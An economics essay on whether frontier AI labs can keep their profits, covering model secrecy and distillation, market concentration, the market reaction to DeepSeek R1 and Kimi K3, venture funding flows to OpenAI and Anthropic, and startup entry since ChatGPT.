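*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies Teece's framework to generative AI and finds that patents do little to protect models. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has been public since Google researchers published it in 2017. Secrecy and skill protect models better. A lab can hide its model's weights, training data and methods, and its engineers learn much of what they know through trial and error that isn't in textbooks. Genetic engineering similarly spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it by working alongside the pioneers.

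However, a lab's secrets can leak. In early 2023 Meta began to share the weights of its Llama model with selected researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or models derived directly from it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept winning customers, so the leak is stronger evidence that models can be copied than that copying destroys profits. Engineers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, which is partly why Azoulay and his colleagues doubt that secrecy will keep rivals out for long.

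Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of extracting about 16 million exchanges from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that distillation works less well for long tasks. If a copy has a 1 percent chance at each step of departing from what the original would have done, it departs at least once in about 10 percent of ten-step tasks and 63 percent of hundred-step tasks. The copy has learned only from situations the original got into, so it has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Labs also hide most of their models' intermediate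 reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

These obstacles did not keep Moonshot far behind. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects that require finished spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Either distillation works better than the theory suggests or Moonshot learned to train such skills itself. Either way, a leading lab's secrets protected its lead for only a limited time.

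### Whether the design has settled

Azoulay and his colleagues think the transformer may be AI's dominant design, though they leave room for alternatives. If they are right, then under Teece's framework competition will shift toward scale and cost, which favors companies with the most computing power.

A capability jump could strengthen or weaken the leading labs, depending on where it comes from. If it comes from training larger transformers, it favors the labs that can afford to train them. A new architecture could make part of their investment obsolete, as Boeing's design did to de Havilland's. Chips and data centers would probably keep their value, since most new architectures would need them too, so the labs would be less exposed than an aircraft maker whose factory was built for an outdated design.

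### Who owns the complementary assets

Because Azoulay and his colleagues expect knowledge to spread, their forecast of a concentrated industry rests on complementary assets. They list six:

- the computing environment for training models
- the capacity to run trained models for customers
- expertise in safety and governance
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- large amounts of non-public training data
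- feedback from users that improves the model, which then attracts more users

They predict that the companies that control these assets will form an oligopoly at the model layer and that newcomers will build applications on top, much as app developers build on Apple's and Google's smartphone platforms.

Computing power is the strongest item on the list. In early 2024 Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. User feedback is weaker, because Azoulay and his colleagues thought it was too early to say whether it would favor large firms. Safety expertise could become a barrier if customers or regulators demand it. In MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay said that for companies that need such expertise, "the only games in town are the big players."

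The forecast also has exceptions. Academic researchers produced a rival to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, soon after it appeared, because the training data were mostly public and the users were scientists who did not need a polished service. Azoulay and his colleagues allow that the decisive asset may not have emerged yet, so the eventual oligopoly could include companies that did not exist when they wrote.

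A more serious problem for the labs is that some of them do not own the most important asset. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud and distribution, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on cloud companies and chipmakers that also sell to their rivals. By Teece's reasoning, part of the profit from a better model should go to those suppliers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, according to Taboga. So even if labs cannot keep the profits of a better model, the AI industry could still be concentrated among their suppliers.

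Azoulay and his colleagues thought the best hope for avoiding an oligopoly was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to strengthen its other businesses. They had Meta in mind, but Meta has since retreated, introducing its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Chinese companies have taken over the role. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. Azoulay and his colleagues were right that depending on Meta was risky, but they did not foresee how many other companies would have a reason to give their models away.

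### Economies of scale and the threat of entry

Economies of scale are another argument for concentration. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on training and $1 to produce each million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If it sells a billion of these million-token units, its average cost is $3 per unit. A rival with an identical model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $21. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can do different jobs, such as checking code and planning a holiday.

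In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek concluded from these costs that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier, where older chips and less specialized engineers are enough. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead.

The lead was gone a little over a year later. In a revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from the two top-ranked models without knowing which was which, the leader won only about 55 percent of the time. Prices barely covered running costs. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products each gain by undercutting the other until the price falls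 to the cost of producing one more unit. Customers benefit, but neither firm recovers its training costs.

Firms cannot lose money forever, so the number of labs depends on how fast costs and revenues grow. Suppose the labs together earn $100 billion a year after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each one $20 billion. The market can support five labs. If the cost triples, it can support only three if earnings double, but six if they quadruple. Spending on computing for frontier models had been about tripling each year, but Korinek and Vipra could not say whether revenue would keep up.

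Digital platforms went through a similar period, in which many firms entered and lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra note that the hope of those profits drew so many firms in. Expecting one or two winners to take the market can therefore increase entry at first and still lead to concentration, so a rising number of labs is poor evidence against the claim.

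A market with few sellers can still be contestable, meaning that the threat of new entrants stops the existing firms from charging much more than their costs. For AI models, that would require newcomers to get chips, staff and data on roughly the same terms as the leaders, and customers to be able to switch. The leaders would also have to avoid selling below cost to drive out newcomers and tying up suppliers with exclusive contracts. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to protect these conditions instead of aiming for a particular number of firms.

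Elon Musk's xAI is their main evidence of contestability. It was founded in March 2023 and had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months. But Musk is a very unusual founder. During 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of three smaller AI companies (Inflection, Adept and Character.ai), and Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs were important in those deals. A newcomer that fails can resell its chips, but not a training run that produced an uncompetitive model. The frontier therefore seems contestable for a few very rich companies and their backers, but hardly at all for an ordinary startup.

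### Closed models and customers who stay

A lab that cannot stop rivals from building good models may still keep its customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (revised November 2026) analyzes a setting in which a company builds an application on an incumbent lab's model and, in a second period, can stay or switch to a rival's. The incumbent sets a high or low fee and decides how much to publish about its model. Publishing more makes the model easier to adapt, so the company uses it more. But some of the published material also makes it easier to switch to the rival's model.

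As the customer uses the model, its engineers learn how that model behaves, and this makes staying cheaper. If the two labs charge the same in the second period, the customer stays when

kQ ≥ η,

where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much each unit of use teaches it, and η is the incumbent's openness. The incumbent has three sensible strategies. It can "harvest", charging a high fee for a fully open model and then losing the customer. It can "defend", charging the same fee but publishing little enough to keep the customer. Or it can "dominate", charging a low fee so that the customer learns a great deal and stays even though the model is fairly open.

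The table shows the incumbent's total profit from each strategy in an example where the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness runs from 0 to 1.5.

| Learning per unit of use (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

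Secrecy is therefore most profitable when experience with a model is moderately valuable. If that experience has little value, the incumbent cannot profitably keep the customer, and if it has a lot, the incumbent does not need secrecy. In the main model, secrecy keeps the customer from leaving after the rival has arrived. It can keep the rival out only in an extension where the rival must pay to enter.

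The analysis assumes that the two labs' models are about equally capable, so it describes how a lab might keep earning money after losing its lead. It also depends on the customer's experience being specific to one model. If much of that experience carries over to a rival's model, the incumbent has a harder time keeping the customer, so it matters how easily customers switch in practice.

### How markets reacted to two challengers

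Two Chinese releases tested how much investors valued a lead. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish its weights. Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of model capability, and its prices were closer to its American rivals' than R1's had been. Running the index's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, about 29 percent less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 percent less than with Claude Fable 5, but Kimi K3 wrote at less than half their speed.

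Taboga compared how prices moved around the two releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |

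The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In 2025 investors sold chipmakers, apparently because DeepSeek's low reported costs led them to expect that AI would need fewer chips. In 2026 two other Chinese developers lost the most. Zhipu had made the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared, and MiniMax sold a similar product. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops models but has a cloud and many other businesses, hardly moved. The 2026 losses fit Teece's framework, since the companies that lost the most had a good model but few complementary assets.

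These figures do not isolate the effect of the releases. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July investors also reacted to a wider fall in chip stocks and to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga chose the periods after reading market commentary on when prices moved, and the DeepSeek period starts four days after the release. Neither comparison adjusts for how each stock usually moves with the market. The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people may be setting the price. Still, Zhipu's 35 percent fall in two trading days is hard to explain by general news, because global stocks fell only 1.7 percent. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is much less reliable.

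A service also depends on more than its model. Within days, demand for Kimi exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 and took first place on the capability index. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but no public evidence confirms this.

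### Many tokens, less money

Customers have moved a lot of work to open-weight models, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga estimates that the four leading American labs' closed models handled 64 percent of the platform's tokens in a week of January 2025 and 62 percent a year later. By July 2026 their share was 23 percent. DeepSeek R1 therefore did not drive customers away immediately, and most of the shift came in the first half of 2026. The labs' weekly volume still grew from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens over the 18 months, while the total rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion.

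Some of this reflects multi-homing, in which a customer uses several suppliers' models at once. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), written by a venture capital partner, reports that Chinese models accounted for 58 percent of the tokens that American companies processed on OpenRouter by mid-July. Minevich advises companies to send their hardest work to frontier models and the rest to cheap open ones. Other companies have switched completely, such as the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its users' behavior is weak evidence of how easily a bank that has built its internal systems around one lab could switch.

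Minevich, citing an analysis of OpenRouter's data, writes that Anthropic has about 12 percent of the tokens but roughly half of the spending. If so, its customers pay on average about seven times as much per token as other companies' customers. Anthropic's token share adds only 144 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, but its spending share adds 2,500, which alone exceeds the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

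A modest lead in performance can justify a large price difference. In mid-2025, according to a study that Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, while open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance. Suppose a task takes a million tokens, and the closed model completes it 95 percent of the time and the open model 85 percent. The closed model costs $1.63 more but fails 10 percentage points less often, so it is the better choice whenever a failure costs more than about $16. Half an hour of an engineer's time to fix a failure costs more than that. A misfiled customer email costs much less, so that work moves to the cheaper model.

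Taboga suggests instead that customers may pay the premium to avoid moving their data, tools and habits to another supplier, or because they want a company they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. If customers pay to avoid failures, the lab's premium disappears once an open model becomes reliable enough for the task, but if they pay to avoid switching, the lab can keep charging it for a while after losing its lead. The rapid shift in tokens during 2026 suggests that switching costs are low for routine work, but it is weaker evidence about the difficult work that brings in most of the money.

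Neither explanation shows that the labs make lasting profits, because spending on tokens is revenue and a frontier model may cost more to run as well as to train. The pattern resembles Vipra and Korinek's 2023 prediction that a few firms would set prices for the best models while others competed for the remaining demand, though they did not expect that demand to include most of the tokens.

### Commodity or widening lead

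The case that models are becoming a commodity rests on how quickly rivals have caught up. By mid-2026 open-weight models were only months behind closed ones, and in June OpenRouter's analysts saw no sign that the gap was widening. Open-source software is a precedent. After it spread in the 1990s, software companies still made profits, but many of those profits moved to databases, cloud services and support, which used free software as an input. The companies that profited controlled something scarce, while some firms whose main product had become free lost heavily.

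The case for a widening lead rests on what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better internal models uses them to build the next generation faster than its rivals can. If further progress does not become too much harder each time, the leader moves further ahead with every round until nobody else can compete. METR's finding that Anthropic's research has accelerated is the best evidence so far for the first part of this loop.

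The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays constant. Suppose open-weight developers always match what the leaders could do six months earlier. If progress doubles in speed, they will still be six months behind, but the gap in ability will be twice as large. That larger gap could be worth much more to customers with difficult work. But trailing developers can use AI, including models they rent from the leaders, to speed up their research, which would shorten the lag. A lab could deny them the use of its best model by keeping it internal, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

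The evidence of a narrow gap dates from the middle of 2026, before METR's measurements in October, so it cannot show whether acceleration has widened the lead since. Until then, the evidence supported a moderate version of the commodity case. A leading lab could charge a large premium for the hardest work, but it had to keep releasing better models to keep that premium, and routine work went to the cheapest provider. Such a market can produce enormous revenue without the secure profits that people who believe in permanent dominance are counting on.

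Whether a lab can keep its profits matters less to founders than to investors in the labs, because a lab can wipe out a startup's product without making a lasting profit. If competition drives down the price of models, labs have more reason to sell finished products, where customers are harder to lose, and they may enter startups' markets sooner. But cheap open-weight models would lower a startup's costs and free it from depending on a lab that competes with it. An investor who doubts that the labs will earn monopoly profits can still believe that they will put many of the companies built on their models out of business.

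## Where venture investors have put their money

If investors expect a few labs to take most of the market, they should put more money into those labs and less into everyone else. The scale of their investment in those labs is unprecedented in venture capital. The evidence that they have invested less elsewhere is much weaker, because American startups outside AI have received slightly more money since 2024.

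Startups raise money in rounds by selling new shares at an agreed price. The traditional buyers are venture capital funds, which invest for pension funds, university endowments and other institutions. Large companies now buy many of the shares too, and databases that track venture funding include their investments in the same totals.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Investors put a little over $500 billion into startups worldwide in 2025, according to KPMG figures in InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. They invested more than that in the first half of 2026, though the main data providers disagree somewhat about the total since January.

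| Data provider | January–September 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $679bn | $159bn | −25% |
| CB Insights | $698bn | $187bn | −15% |
| KPMG | $731bn | $171bn | −25% |

The Crunchbase figures appear in the Chinese business site Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) and International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The CB Insights figures appear in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The KPMG total is the sum of the first two quarters, from KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), and the third, from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

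Estimates of AI's share of venture funding differ mostly because data providers disagree about which non-AI deals to count. For the third quarter, Crunchbase found $102 billion of AI funding and CB Insights found $103 billion, but CB Insights' total for all venture funding was $28 billion higher. AI's share was therefore 64 percent by Crunchbase's count and 55 percent by CB Insights'. CB Insights defines venture deals broadly, and its list of Europe's largest that quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

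Trends in the number of deals are harder to establish. CB Insights counted about 23,500 deals in the nine months, 18 percent fewer than a year earlier, and its third-quarter count fell 23 percent. But many deals become public months late. In October 2025, KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong, driven by AI* (2025) reported 7,579 deals for the third quarter, and three months later KPMG had raised that count to 9,434. The first count was about a fifth too low. If CB Insights' counts grow similarly, late reporting explains much of the third-quarter fall, but less of the fall in the earlier months.

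The number of venture deals in the United States is rising. *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a quarterly report by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, estimates that investors made 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, including deals not yet disclosed. That pace is 18 percent above 2025's.

### The share of OpenAI and Anthropic

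OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May brought the two companies' total for the first half of the year to $217 billion.

Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* put the two labs' share of all venture money for American startups at over 60 percent, citing PitchBook. The labs actually took 53 percent of PitchBook's $412.7 billion total for the half-year. They took 61 percent of the $355.9 billion that went to AI startups, and Axios probably confused the two totals.

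Their share of the world total was about 43 percent, according to Huxiu. This fits their 53 percent share of American venture money, because American startups received roughly four-fifths of the world total, which implies a worldwide share of a little over 42 percent. By the end of September the worldwide share had fallen to about a third, because OpenAI raised only another $10 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic raised nothing.

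Even 53 percent slightly overstates the two labs' share of new money. Stanford and colleagues note that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round. Without that sum, the labs' share of American funding is 51 percent.

### What was left for everyone else

American startups raised $412.7 billion in six months, of which $217 billion went to the labs and $195.7 billion to all other startups. In the whole of 2024, American startups, including the labs, raised $215.2 billion. Startups other than the labs were therefore raising money almost twice as fast as the entire market had two years earlier.

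But much of that remainder went to other very large companies. xAI raised $20 billion, Google's self-driving car company Waymo $16 billion, Jeff Bezos's AI startup Prometheus $12 billion, and the data company Databricks $7 billion. PitchBook's data allow a better comparison, by sector and round size. In the table, the figures for non-AI startups and large rounds come from subtraction, and the last column doubles the half-year figures to make them comparable with the full years.

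| American venture funding ($bn) | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First half doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All startups | 215 | 319 | 413 | 825 |
| AI startups | 116 | 209 | 356 | 712 |
| Other startups | 99 | 110 | 57 | 114 |
| Rounds of $100 million or more | 121 | 214 | 361 | 723 |
| Rounds under $100 million | 94 | 106 | 51 | 103 |

Rounds under $100 million fell from 43.8 percent of the money in 2024 to 12.5 percent in early 2026, but the dollars invested in them hardly changed. Their share shrank because the money in larger rounds grew sixfold. The same is true of startups outside AI.

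Huxiu describes the 12.5 percent as the share of early-stage funding, but the figure is based on the size of rounds, and young companies now raise very large ones. Of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more in the third quarter, five were less than about four years old. PitchBook estimates that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a record pace.

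The total invested in small rounds has held steady but is spread over more deals. It averaged about $6.1 million per deal in 2024 and $5.3 million in 2026, a drop of 13 percent before inflation, at a time when AI coding tools have made software cheaper to build. The deal counts used for these averages include rounds of every size, but large rounds are too few to matter much.

So the labs do not seem to have taken money from other startups in absolute terms. But the totals don't show whether those startups would have received more without the labs. During a boom, investors might have doubled their spending on small rounds too.

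Money is also concentrating within the application layer. The Chinese investment firm Jinqiu tracked 25 venture firms, which joined 413 rounds worth about $54 billion in total in the third quarter of 2026. According to Huxiu, AI applications for businesses were the largest group, with 73 deals. Three companies took 57 percent of that group's money: Cognition, which makes a coding agent, the legal software company Harvey, and Lovable, which lets people build apps by describing them. None of the three is a frontier lab, so investors expect some application companies to survive the labs' next models.

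### Who supplied the money

Venture funds could not have paid for rounds of this size alone. American funds raised $67 billion from their investors in 2025, the least in nine years, while startups received $320 billion, according to the National Venture Capital Association's yearbook (NVCA, 2026). Hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and corporations supplied much of the difference.

Huxiu cites a July 2026 PitchBook note reporting that rounds with at least one corporate investor made up 87.9 percent of American AI deal value, a record. This figure overstates how much corporations invested, because it counts the other investors' money in those rounds too. In Anthropic's $65 billion round, for example, Google provided $10 billion and Amazon $5 billion, together less than a quarter. Stanford and colleagues describe the same total, $15 billion, as committed earlier, so it is probably the same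 money.

Nvidia put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026. Its stakes include $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in xAI. Since it backs three rival labs, it cannot be betting on any one of them to win, and it gains from AI spending whichever lab leads.

A supplier can also justify an investment that would look poor to anyone else. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends $8 billion of that on chips that cost the chipmaker $2 billion to make. The chipmaker's net cost is 10 − 8 + 2 = $4 billion, so it would still break even if the shares lost 60 percent of their value. This advantage disappears if the lab would have bought the chips anyway with other people's money, or if the chipmaker could have sold them to someone else. While chips are scarce, the chipmaker probably could have sold them elsewhere,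 in which case the investment costs it the full $10 billion.

Cloud companies have a similar motive, since their investments often come with long contracts for computing power. Google also trains models that compete with Anthropic's, so its stake in Anthropic protects it if Gemini loses customers to Claude. Google also gets some of the money back when Anthropic pays for its cloud services. A supplier could rationally make all these investments even if it expected models to become a commodity.

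Much of the labs' money came from companies that don't normally fund small startups, so it probably displaced less venture money than its size suggests. The growing concentration of venture money in large funds may be a greater danger to new companies. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* found that funds of $500 million or more held 58.7 percent of the venture industry's uninvested money, up from 39.9 percent a decade earlier. Huxiu reports that five firms raised 73 percent of all new fund money in the first quarter of 2026, and that investors launched only 101 first-time American funds in 2025, the fewest since 2011.

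Small funds often write a startup's first check, so a shortage of them could mean fewer companies entering the market a few years later. Expectations about labs are one possible cause of a shortage. Another is that few startups have gone public since 2021, so institutions have received little money back from their venture funds and have less to put into new ones.

J.P. Morgan's Ginger Chambless, in the *Venture Monitor*, sees venture firms splitting into two groups. One buys large stakes in a few frontier companies, much as investors finance infrastructure, and the other backs only early-stage startups. Companies that fit neither strategy have a much harder time raising money. These include expensive startups that investors do not see as likely winners. Fear of displacement by frontier labs should also deter investment in these startups first.

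### What the investors had to believe

The labs' very large funding rounds do not by themselves show that investors expect a capability jump, partly because money can concentrate in these labs as computing costs rise. If a lab's spending on computing power kept tripling each year, it would rise ninefold in two years. American AI funding grew about sixfold between 2024 and the annualized pace of early 2026. Anthropic's $65 billion would pay for only about a twelfth of the computing power it has committed to buy.

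Revenue growth is another reason Anthropic's valuation has risen. Between February and May 2026, its valuation before new money rose 2.6-fold, from $350 billion to $900 billion. Its annualized revenue had grown almost twelvefold in the ten months to late May, an average of 2.1-fold every three months, so growth that had already happened could explain most of the higher valuation.

To earn 20 percent a year for five years, an investor who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion needs the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion at the end. If similar companies then sell for six times their annual revenue, Anthropic will need revenue of $400 billion, or 8.5 times its May level, which requires growth of 53 percent a year. Even in its slower third quarter, revenue grew at a rate of more than fourfold a year. The investor can therefore justify the price while expecting growth to slow a great deal,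 without assuming any jump in capability. She does have to believe that Anthropic will keep its customers and eventually make a profit from them.

Some evidence points to expectations of dominance. Stanford and colleagues write that hopes of "fast revenue growth and market capture" are pushing the largest valuations higher. The median AI company raising a fourth or later major round (Series D or beyond) in 2026 was valued at $4.25 billion, 6.6 times the $644 million median for other companies at that stage. In the first major round (Series A), the median was $83 million for AI companies, about twice the $44 million for others. OpenAI and Anthropic alone cannot explain these gaps, because two extreme values barely move a median. Investors seem to pay most for companies that already look like winners, though those companies also have the fastest-growing sales.

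Isolating the role of belief would ideally mean comparing the prices investors pay for labs with similar revenue and costs but different prospects of a jump. The few leading labs differ in too many other ways for that comparison. The closest substitute is to look at a lab with hardly any revenue.

### Money for new model developers

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as much as Databricks and half as much as OpenAI in the same quarter. Its investors cannot have based their decision on revenue, as Anthropic's could. They must think that a large jump in AI capabilities is possible and that a newcomer might make it.

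Investors who expect a jump in AI capabilities don't necessarily expect today's labs to dominate. Those who think the next breakthrough will come from more computing power will back the labs that have the most, while those who think it will come from a new idea may prefer a small team pursuing one.

Several other developers have raised large sums. France's Mistral raised $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and $3.5 billion a year later, the largest European round of its quarter. Advanced Machine Intelligence, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1 billion in early 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). Jinqiu's sample for the third quarter contains seven rounds for model developers, averaging nearly $700 million each. Crunchbase found that half of all venture money invested worldwide that quarter went to companies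 founded since 2022. That half excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, but it includes builders of chips and data centers as well as labs.

Investors were still funding new model developers, but these sums may not be enough to compete at the frontier. The $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence is about 2 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of the year. It can pay for research on a different approach and perhaps one large training run, but not for years of competition in which costs triple annually. A challenger with a good result would have to raise far more, so its current backers depend on other investors being willing to provide the money.

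AI companies could also sell themselves to larger firms, which PitchBook expects them to do more often than go public. On October 13, its *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, and that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, another AI startup. xAI had already merged into SpaceX in a deal worth $250 billion, and SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for the coding tool Cursor.

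The prospect of a buyout makes new labs more attractive to fund, but it also makes a large funding round weak evidence of lasting competition. If Nvidia buys Reflection, OpenAI and Anthropic will still have a rival in the model layer, but it will belong to the company that already sells most of the world's AI chips.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters wrote that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. These worries are mostly about how much the AI industry will earn and spend, and they give little indication of how its profits will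 be divided among the labs and everyone else.

Nobody can yet tell from quarterly data whether venture investors reacted. Crunchbase's latest figures stop at October 2, and data providers usually publish fourth-quarter reports in January.

Outside Anthropic and OpenAI, worldwide venture funding held steady or rose between the second and third quarters. Bishop (2026), in *Rocket fuel*, reported that American funding dropped 40 percent over that period, but the second quarter included Anthropic's $65 billion round, and the third had nothing larger than OpenAI's $10 billion. Without those two rounds, worldwide funding went from $147 billion to $149 billion by Crunchbase's figures, from $162 billion to $161 billion by KPMG's, and from $155 billion to $177 billion by CB Insights'.

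In mid-October OpenAI was still trying to persuade investors that it was worth $1.43 trillion, 68 percent more than in March. PitchBook estimated its value at close to $1 trillion, which was also above the March valuation. PitchBook's analyst thought the $1.43 trillion valuation depended partly on OpenAI reaching $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year.

The companies that build data centers were in more trouble. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were yielding 15 percent in October, while the journalists at Newcomer estimated that its plans required rates closer to 6 percent. On $10 billion of debt, yearly interest would be $1.5 billion at the higher rate and $600 million at the lower one. Another builder, Firmus, withdrew its planned share sale. If such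 companies build less or charge more, every lab that rents computing power will suffer, and a new lab will suffer more than Google, which has its own data centers. A loss of confidence in AI spending could therefore leave the model layer more concentrated, even while lowering the leaders' valuations.

Interest rates also affect valuations. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September, and the yield on ten-year government bonds was above 5 percent in the autumn. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits most, so they hurt companies that investors expect to last more than those they expect to be displaced. For example, if the discount rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, a firm that earns $10 million a year and that nobody expects a lab to displace loses 17 percent of its value, falling from $100 million to $83 million. If investors see a 15 percent chance of displacement each year,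 the firm loses only 7 percent, falling from $40 million to $37 million. The price of a leading lab could therefore fall by a larger percentage than that of a threatened startup, even if investors remain just as confident that the lab will dominate.

If investors came to doubt that the leading labs will dominate, money should shift from those labs to their challengers and to application companies. Funding would instead fall for all of them if investors lost confidence in AI as a whole, and the labs with the least revenue would probably lose their backers first. The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will make these patterns harder to identify. Once a lab goes public, its fundraising drops out of the venture statistics, so the leaders' share will fall even if investors are as convinced as ever that they will win.

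## How many startups still enter and what they build

Most new companies never raise venture capital, so funding data don't include them. Business registers and directories cover far more of them, and by those counts more people have started firms since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in industries where AI can do more of the work. The new firms are mostly small, and nearly all of those that sell AI products rely on someone else's model. More firms can therefore sell AI applications even as the market for models becomes more concentrated.

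### Entry since ChatGPT

Four research teams have compared industries or places that generative AI affects strongly with less affected ones, before and after ChatGPT's release. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

Three of the four teams studied the United States: Bena, Bian and Giannetti in *Prompted to Start* (2026), Gupta, Qian and colleagues in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026), and Marchesi and Tang in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* The Marchesi and Tang paper is an early summary, and their later results appear in *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026). Cai, Gu and colleagues studied China in *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025).

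| Study | Data | What makes a group exposed | Extra entry after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | Business directory, 286 industries, 2020–2024 | Workers do tasks that people often give to Claude | About 20% |
| Bena and colleagues | Applications for tax numbers, about 20 sectors, 2020 to April 2025 | Same | 4–6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Startup databases, 8,665 industry-state pairs, mid-2021 to early 2025 | Workers do tasks that generative AI could do | About 6% |
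| Marchesi and Tang | American industries | AI can help with the work of starting a firm | Over 10% |
| Cai and colleagues | Chinese company register, 166,156 map cells, 2021–2024 | Someone there filed an AI patent in 2010–2019 | About 5 firms per cell each quarter |

The 20 percent figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 4 to 47 percent. It also describes a typical industry better than the whole economy, because the calculation gives every industry equal weight, whether it gains seven new firms a year or 700. Seven is the median in the directory, and a 20 percent rise there means only one or two more firms. The tax-number data cover many more businesses, but their broad sectors mix exposed industries with unexposed ones, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The true figure is likely to lie between the two estimates.

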